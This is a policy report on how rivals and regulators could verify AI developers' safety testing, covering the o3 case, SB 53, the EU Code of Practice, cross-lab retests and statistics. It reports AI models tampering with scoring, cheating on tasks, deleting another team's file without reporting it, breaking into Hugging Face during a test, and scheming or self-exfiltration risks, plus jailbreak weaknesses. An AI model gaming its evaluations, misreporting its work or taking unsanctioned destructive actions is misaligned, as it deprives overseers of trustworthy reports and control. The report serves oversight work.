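# Verifying that a competing AI developer has not shortened its safety testing before release

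## What a competitor would have to check

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a new AI model before its developer puts it to use. Testers check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, how it behaves when it works unsupervised, and whether its safeguards hold. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do most of this testing themselves, under safety policies they wrote. Longer testing delays release, so each developer has a reason to cut its testing short and to suspect that its competitors already do. Governments whose countries compete in AI have the same problem.

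Testing leaves traces, such as dates, payrolls, computer logs and saved files, which a rival developer or state could in principle check. These could help establish how a model was tested, but not whether it is safe, since a thorough test can miss a danger and an untested model may be harmless.

### From training to release

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Employees usually use a model before customers do, a stage called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's safety work by stage. The company contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them during internal use, and guards against misuse once the public has access.

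Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or the improvement of AI itself. For each test, staff decide beforehand what score would be a warning sign. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which can accept them or ask for "deep dives", slower work such as attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies, or assessments by outside evaluators. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a further report on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Throughout, the testers try to draw out the most the model can do (elicitation), using its strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses a request. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound of the model's abilities.

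Outsiders do part of the testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, named four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that would assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models.

### The parts of a testing effort

An accusation that a rival "shortened its testing" could mean that it spent fewer days, fewer staff hours or less computing power, left out some risks, or tested one version of the model and released another. These are separate claims, because a developer can do any one of these things while the rest of its testing looks intact.

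Calendar days are the easiest measure to count and probably the least informative. Anthropic (2026) reports, in its online log of changes to its safety policy, that a round of tests in 2024 finished three days past the deadline. The extra days let staff improve their elicitation, which made the evaluations better. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Time therefore matters, but dates alone would not reveal whether a developer had left a model in "testing" for a month while the testers worked on another launch.

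A developer can cut staff hours most easily where expert work is optional. Suppose it keeps its usual four weeks and runs every automated test on its list, but doesn't bring in biologists or people hired to attack the model. A competitor who checked only the days, the compute and the list of risks would not notice the cut.

Compute is harder to see from outside. One standard elicitation technique, best-of-N sampling, lets the model attempt a problem N times and counts its best attempt. A tester who allows one attempt where a hundred would be proper uses about 99 percent less compute on that test, and can still list the test as done. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its own evaluations had lacked best-of-N, though it judged the resulting risk to be low. Its first policy had also set a figure of 1 percent of compute for elicitation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible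 Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced this in October 2024 with a general requirement to match the effort of likely adversaries, because specific methods go out of date. That reason is sensible, but the new requirement is much more open to dispute than a percentage, which an auditor could have checked against a computer log.

Developers who do all the testing they promise may still test for different risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, compares the policies of twelve companies. In March 2025, Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's also covered automated AI research and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims. Cohere, which sells to businesses, looked instead at harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.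 Each company could truthfully report complete testing against its own list of risks. Developers can also change their lists, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it moved persuasion from its safety framework to its other policies.

The last claim is that the version tested is the version released. A developer who tests a checkpoint thoroughly and then trains it for another month has genuine records of tests on a different model. But honest developers also run tests on versions that differ from the one they release. OpenAI may measure dangerous abilities on a separate variant, built so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. It also says that a model it compresses or fine-tunes from one below its "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a large jump in ability. Nearly every developer would therefore fail a rule that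 the tested and released files must be identical. The checker instead needs a record of how the versions relate and which tests each one went through.

Better tools make all of these counts harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October. Staff had built an automated system and compared it with bounties run from April to September on the company's filters for biological weapons. A developer with such a system could drop months of human searching and lose little, at least for that kind of flaw. In 2025, around the release of OpenAI's o3 model, The Decoder relayed reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since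 GPT-4. A competitor could not tell from the shorter schedule alone whether OpenAI had tested less thoroughly or automated the work.

### Why rivals care

In its current policy, Anthropic reasons that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one pauses to build safeguards while others press on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practice can spread by example, but he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. During such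 a pause, less careful competitors can win customers. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, but neither government seems likely to rely on the other's restraint without some way to check it.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have safety rules that take their rivals' conduct into account. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system of High or Critical capability, its framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. OpenAI has since begun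 to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the framework in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, whatever anyone else did, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The February 2026 rewrite made part of that commitment conditional. The conditions concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk.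 If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying until it does. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

If OpenAI cannot tell what its rivals are doing, it has to keep its own standard, whereas Anthropic in the same position is not bound by its promise to match them, although it says it might well pause anyway. Anthropic concedes that "in many cases, we will not have enough information" to know which scenario applies. Both companies' clauses concern safeguards and arguments about risk. The length of testing matters indirectly, because without decent tests nobody knows whether a rival's model has reached the dangerous level or whether its safeguards work.

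### When cutting pays

A little arithmetic shows how good a check has to be. Let G be what a developer gains by cutting its tests, for instance a month of extra sales. Let L be what it loses if others find out, and p the probability that they do. Cutting pays when

G > p × L

In this example, a developer gains G = 100, in any unit, by shortening its safety testing and loses L = 300 if it is exposed, which happens with probability p. Its expected loss is 60 at p = 0.2, which leaves it 40 ahead, and 150 at p = 0.5, which leaves it 50 behind. It breaks even at p = 100/300, so the chance of exposure must exceed one third before the developer expects to be worse off. This assumes that the developer keeps its gain even after exposure, which seems realistic for a model that already has customers. If exposure also wiped out the gain, for example because a regulator withdrew the model, the developer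 would expect to benefit only when (1 − p) × G > p × L, and the threshold would fall to one quarter.

Nobody has good figures for G or L, and G presumably rises when the race is close. Still, one third is well below certainty, so a checker who sees only part of what a developer does may see enough. Weapons inspectors rely on samples for a similar reason.

The probability p comes from verification. Usually the party under scrutiny declares what it did, and someone else checks the declaration against evidence. AI developers already make declarations of a sort in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each risk category and its reasons for going ahead. It does not promise to publish staff hours or compute.

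A check can also accuse a developer who cut nothing. Call the probability of such a false alarm f. An honest developer now expects to lose f × L, so cutting tests is worthwhile when G > (p − f) × L. With f = 0.1 and the same G and L, p has to exceed 0.43 instead of 0.33 to deter cutting. Doubling L to 600 halves the required gap between p and f, but it also doubles the honest developer's expected loss, from 30 to 60. When cheating is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose developers cut testing on 10 releases in 100, and the check has p = 0.5 and f = 0.1. On average, it will catch 5 of the 10 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 90. A company that loosened its own safeguards after each alarm would be reacting to a false one 9 times out of 14.

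### Checking without giving secrets away

More openness would raise p and lower f, but it would also give competitors commercially valuable information. Someone who knows how much compute a standard test used can estimate what the model costs to run, and from that roughly how large it is. Publishing the tests themselves could teach people about weapons or show attackers where the safeguards are weak. Anthropic reserves the right to redact its public risk reports to protect trade secrets and public safety, and to comply with export controls and national security restrictions. A state would have stronger national security concerns. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by showing outside reviewers a nearly complete report and letting them publish their opinion of it, including whether the redactions were fair. The reviewers may not reveal confidential details such as the model's architecture,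 cost or size, so a rival has to trust their judgment.

A competitor would have to check that the released model is the version the developer tested, and a model fingerprint can help. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from the file of weights. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit string, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the weights from the string or to make a different file that gives the same string. A developer can therefore give a competitor the fingerprint on the day testing begins without revealing anything about the model's design, size or quality. If a checker later computes the same string from the released weights, that file is identical to the one fingerprinted when testing began.

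The fingerprint does not show whether anyone tested the file. It also cannot distinguish a trivial change from a large one, because rounding the weights to make the model cheaper to run produces a new string, just as another month of training does. Someone also has to compute the fingerprint from the weights that are serving customers, which normally sit on computers the developer controls. One proposal would start a compulsory waiting period on the day the developer files the fingerprint.

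### Danger before release

All of this takes the public release as the deadline for testing. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because the danger starts when customers drive them, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, and employees may secretly misuse the model. The model may also pursue aims that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. Stopping internal use removes some of these dangers but not theft, which remains possible for as long as the weights exist. METR wants developers to keep testing before release and also to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at a minimum before widespread internal use.

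Developers have since moved some of their checks earlier. OpenAI's framework covers important agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) even if only employees use them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review process before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

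Internal use of a model is harder for a competitor to check than its public release, because usually only the developer knows when its employees began to rely on the model. A company could use an untested model for its own research for three months, run a full set of tests before selling it, and still truthfully declare that it had fully tested the model before release.

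## OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and the disclosure rules now in force

The best-known accusation that a developer shortened its safety testing concerns o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. Five days earlier, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) had reported that testers feared the company was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the testing, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said OpenAI had recently given its staff and other testing groups just days to evaluate new models. Testers of GPT-4, the flagship model of 2023, had six months. One current tester called the change "reckless" and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

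According to The Decoder's account of the report, OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. If so, competition from those companies was part of the reason OpenAI shortened its safety testing, and they also had the most interest in detecting that it had.

The complaint covered fine-tuning as well as time. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by fine-tuning its models, which means training them further on specialised material, to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. This work needs custom data and outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The published record supports this part of the complaint. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, an earlier and smaller model, gives a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o on one biological task and none for anything newer.

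People who had worked on the tests also objected that OpenAI evaluated checkpoints and then released a later version of the model. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. A rival could not measure the difference because it had access only to the released model.

OpenAI said automated tests let it do more testing in less time. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also noted that no standard required fine-tuning tests, and said it followed best practice and documented what it did. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly revised Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not dispute the number of days in any of these replies.

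### What the published record showed

Without the leak, a rival would have had only OpenAI's own documents and whatever the outside testers chose to publish. OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini gives a duration only for METR's testing, which spanned 15 days and used earlier checkpoints. OpenAI gives no dates for its own testing. It ran automated tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then a final automated sweep of the release candidates. A reader could therefore have confirmed part of the checkpoint complaint from the card alone.

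The card gives more detail about the tests themselves. OpenAI's staff ran each model 16 times on each of more than 100 hacking exercises, or over 1,600 runs per model. They also ran 30 attempts to break into a simulated online shop in each of three set-ups, and used 350 questions about virology. A rival with a model of similar size could repeat the hacking exercises, which are public, and estimate how much compute they took, but it could not estimate how many people studied the results or for how long.

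Anyone who relies on such a document should save a copy on the day of release. The version on OpenAI's website now gives its publication date as 1 March 2024, more than a year before the model came out, and includes a section OpenAI added in April 2026.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort at elicitation would produce higher scores. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, METR had disclosed that it received an earlier checkpoint one week before release. The access period of a single tester is a poor guide to the whole testing effort, since a rival comparing the two figures would have seen METR's window roughly double, from one week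 to 15 days, just as the Financial Times' sources were describing a squeeze on testing time.

Even in fifteen days, METR caught o3 cheating in about 1 percent of its attempts. On one task, which was to speed up a program, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR did not think these results showed a significant catastrophic risk, but warned that tests of a finished model support only limited assurances.

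The case does not prove that OpenAI tested o3 too little, because nobody had agreed how much testing was enough. American law set no minimum, and OpenAI's commitments to the British and American governments were voluntary. The comparison with GPT-4 is also imprecise, because the six months may cover the whole period between training and release, while the few days may cover only one group of testers. By 2025 OpenAI could also reuse tests it had built for earlier models.

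A rival also could not question the eight sources. Even insiders do not always have complete information. A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". OpenAI's competitor clause applies only when the company can "rigorously confirm" what a rival has done, and a company with a clause like that could hardly have acted on the newspaper report.

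### Testing time in 2026

Outside testers say they have even less time now. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some get days with a model where they used to get weeks. The article does not identify which developers made the cuts, so a competitor reading it would have reason to suspect all of them.

Each day of testing also accomplishes less than it used to, because more capable models need longer tests that use more compute, and testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use. Suppose a tester wants 12 attempts at each of 100 tasks, each attempt takes six hours, and the cap allows 20 attempts at once. The tester can complete 80 attempts a day and needs 15 days for all 1,200. If a second group takes half the capacity, the tester completes only 600 in those 15 days. The developer could truthfully report a 15-day access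 period in either case.

Some costs are outside the developer's control. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. To do it responsibly, his team would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with ten such flaws could cost up to $1 million before anyone ran a model on it.

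Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testers get short windows and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason not to publish how little time it got, which makes published access periods less reliable as evidence.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, agrees with METR that public release is too late a deadline for testing. A week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

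### California's SB 53

California now requires some of this reporting under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act is a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*).

Under the State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. All the developers that the law covers must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, a figure that Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives, must add summaries of:

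- their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took to follow their own safety framework.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers do not have to state how many days they tested, how many people did the testing, how much compute they used or which checkpoint they examined.

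Large developers must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which gives legal force to promises that were once voluntary. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets its danger thresholds, how it uses outside testers, and how it reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. But the law prescribes no particular standards, as the Assembly committee noted. A developer that promised 20 days of expert testing would have to provide them, so a cautious company lawyer would probably prefer a promise of "appropriate" testing, which would be hard to violate.

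A developer may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. This wording seems to let a company drop a test on the first of the month, release a model on the tenth and announce the change on the thirtieth.

If SB 53 had applied in April 2025, the o3 system card would probably have met most of its requirements for a transparency report, but the public would still have needed a leak to learn that testers had only days. OpenAI would have violated the law by breaking its promise of fine-tuning tests if that promise had been in its framework. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That ban might have covered OpenAI's assurance that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

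Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the act as passed in 2025 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. If a developer has $500 million in annual revenue and a new model brings in a fifth of it, an extra month of sales is worth about $8.3 million. If we treat those sales as the gain G and the maximum fine as the loss L, G is more than eight times L, so a single fine would not deter the developer from shortening its tests even if exposure were certain. Fines for several violations would add up, however, and angry customers could cost the company far more.

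The Attorney General also has to find out about the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise finds that the law has no requirement for independent audits and no dedicated regulator.

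Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, take a kinder view. On their reading, SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while it empowers government bodies to verify what the companies claim. They value the law mainly as a source of evidence for later policy. Yet they also write that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and they treat basic matters, such as how detailed the frameworks should be, as choices the state still has to make. So they and the critics differ less than their tone suggests: California has written down what companies must disclose, and has yet to build much that could check it. (One of the report's writers has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law,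 and another has joined Anthropic, which has to file them.)

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against prescribing particular tests, but a weaker one against requiring developers to report dates, staff hours and compute, which they could do whatever methods they used. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want to go further and make audits mandatory.

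### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has set a non-binding figure for testing time. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety or society. The safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, which is a strong incentive to sign. However, the Code's statement of objectives says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

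Signatories promise to give their testing teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their evaluations. The drafters then give a figure by way of example: in most cases, they consider "at least 20 business days" to be suitable. Twenty business days is four working weeks. Because the figure is an example, and covers only "most" cases, a signatory that allowed ten days could argue that its tests were routine. It would have to make that argument to a regulator with a number in front of it, however, which nobody had in April 2025. METR's 15 days with o3 contained at most 11 business days, a little over half the figure. (The Code appeared three months after that release.)

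What counts towards the 20 days is less clear. Teams assessing separate risks in parallel could presumably all use the same four weeks. Time spent on a checkpoint might count too, since developers need not repeat earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". The Code is stricter once a model is on the market. A developer that deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its earlier safety argument, for instance by training it further, must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed version.

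Signatories must also have the model tested by outside evaluators who do not depend on the developer financially or take direction from it. The Code entitles these evaluators to adequate time under the same standard as the developer's own staff, so the 20-day example applies to them too. A developer may skip outside testing if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. It may also skip this testing if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

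The Code requires adequate compute, staff and engineering support for testers, but again gives no figures. Its rule on elicitation is that testers must at least match what relevant attackers could do, which closely resembles the wording that replaced Anthropic's figure of 1 percent of compute. The Code is firmer about which risks must be assessed. Every signatory has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI could move persuasion out of its own safety framework, but a signatory cannot drop manipulation from its assessment under the Code.

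A common list also helps outsiders compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared eight developers, three of them Chinese, against the Code's provisions on testers.

European fines are large enough to affect a developer's release decision. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act allows fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model brings in a fifth of a large company's revenue, an extra month of sales is worth about 1.7 percent of annual turnover. A 3 percent fine would outweigh that gain, on average, if the chance of exposure were above 56 percent. However, the fine applies to breaches of the Act, and testing for ten days instead of 20 would not automatically be a breach.

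### What regulators see and rivals do not

Signatories send a Model Report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report includes all relevant test results, an account of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Developers must also describe the "access and other resources" they gave to internal and outside testers. The reporting clause does not list time, staff and compute individually, but it should cover them when read together with the rules on testing teams. Only national security law justifies redactions.

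The public gets only a summary, and only when one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer may remove commercially sensitive information. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still calls the summaries a significant improvement, because some companies had published no safety framework and many model cards left out safety evaluations entirely.

The table compares the minimum that each audience receives about a large developer's testing. A company may always publish more.

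| Part of the testing effort | California's public report | EU public summary | EU Model Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | Release date only | No duty to state | Time given to testers, on a natural reading |
| Staff hours | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | No duty to state | Staffing of test teams, on the same reading |
| Compute | No duty to state | No duty to state | Compute budget, on the same reading, and elicitation methods |
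| Risks covered | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | High-level results | Results for each systemic risk, with samples |
| Version tested | No duty to state | No duty to state | Descriptions of the released versions, and how scores compare across versions |

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The summaries give officials some view of internal deployment, which rivals can hardly see, but rivals do not receive them. The developer does not have to report how long the assessment took.

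In California, developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. In Europe, signatories keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least ten years after release and give them to the AI Office on request. An investigator could therefore reconstruct a shortened test long after the launch if the developer recorded it honestly.

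A regulator may still see the evidence too late to affect the release. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can give a developer it considers to be acting in good faith up to 15 more business days. The developer then sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. This report can omit the account of the tests and the testers' resources, so a model might be on the market for three weeks before any official learns how long the testing took.

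The AI Act requires the AI Office to treat what it receives as confidential. If a Model Report showed that testers had eight days, the AI Office could question the developer or open a case. A competitor would learn about the testing period only if the AI Office acted publicly or someone leaked the report.

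## Retesting a rival's model after release

A competitor who cannot see the AI Office's files can still test a model once it is on sale, as can anyone with an account, and compare the results with the developer's system card. Developers already test each other's models. In summer 2026 Anthropic (2026) ran simulations designed to bring out harmful behaviour in AI agents, using models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as well as its own. Such tests measure how a model behaves, and a rival has to infer from the results how thoroughly the developer tested it.

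### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) ran its tests through Anthropic's public API, the connection that outside programmers use to send requests to a model. It usually left reasoning on, so the model worked through a problem before answering.

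For the exchange, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model because they would have interfered with the tests. A rival testing without this cooperation would have faced all of the safeguards, and often could not have told whether the model had refused a request or a filter had blocked it.

The Claude models followed their instructions well under pressure. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the instructions and tried to trick each model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. On questions that tempt a model to invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more things up. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, which means secretly working against the people using the model. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models resistant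 to jailbreaks and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse.

One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests shows how a retest can mislead. It used 60 forbidden questions with roughly 20 variations of each, or about 1,200 prompts per model, and an automated grader scored the answers. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. They had a real weakness, since they sometimes answered harmful questions put in the past tense. But OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that the grader had caused most of the gap. It often marked tactful refusals as failures, and Claude gave more of these than OpenAI's models did. A competitor that published only the raw scores would have overstated Claude's weakness.

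The exchange was also a poor check on system cards, because each company ran its own tests instead of repeating the other's. It was better at finding gaps in test coverage. Anthropic's tests included whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which OpenAI called specialised domains that it did not prioritise. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them.

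A developer can also withdraw access. In the same month, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude to build new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

### Gray Swan's tracker

A competitor can also rely on tests by a third party. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. It contains reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary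 the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
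| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's or to Gemini 4 Neon's. The large differences are harder to dismiss, but they do not consistently separate one developer from another, since Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent.

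Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes a low score more believable, but it also means a sceptical rival cannot repeat the test exactly and has to trust Gray Swan, which has business ties to the companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises testing services to AI developers. *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* mentions that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, whose model ranked first. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also publishes the results for each model and environment, so outsiders can at least check whether one odd scenario explains a ranking.

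### Models with downloadable weights

Retesting is much easier when the developer lets people download the weights. Testers can run the model on their own computers, so the developer cannot close their accounts, watch the tests or change the model halfway through. Two testers can compare file hashes to confirm they have the same model, and anyone who doubts their results can repeat the work a year later. Testers can also run the kind of fine-tuning tests that critics said OpenAI had neglected.

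Many of these models are Chinese. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from Z.ai and Moonshot, and at least one from the American chipmaker Nvidia, were among the worst cheaters in Gray Swan's test. American officials can download a Moonshot model and test it without asking anyone in China. To test GPT-6.2 Astra, Chinese officials need access through OpenAI or an intermediary, because OpenAI does not release the model's weights. So the United States can currently learn more about Chinese models from this check than China can about American ones.

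Tests of downloadable weights may not show how the model behaves for customers, because the developer may add filters to the version it hosts or run a different version altogether. If the developer published no figures to compare results with, the tester can still learn how the model behaves but cannot show that the developer made a false claim.

### When the results disagree

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed none of 100 test runs. The model may still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 100 clean runs is

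(1 − p)^100

This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3 percent, so statisticians call 3 percent the 95 percent upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound. Outsiders then run the same test 200 times and find 12 failures, a rate of 6 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 10 percent.

If the true rate were exactly 6 percent, the developer would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of seeing no failures. But the outsiders' figure is also uncertain, so a fairer calculation uses all 300 runs. If both sides ran the same test on the same model, the 12 failures could have fallen anywhere among those runs, and the chance that all 12 would fall in the outsiders' 200 is about 0.7 percent, or 1 in 145. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the developer should be asked to explain the difference.

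The rival should not accuse the developer of lying yet. A rival who made 100 such comparisons with honest developers could have up to an even chance of finding at least one gap this unlikely. The calculation also treats every run as independent, while testers often repeat the same prompts. Suppose the outsiders ran 40 prompts five times each and all 12 failures came from just three of them, while the developer ran 20 similar prompts five times each and had no failures. There is a 29 percent chance that all three of those prompts would end up in the outsiders' set, so the gap would be little reason for suspicion.

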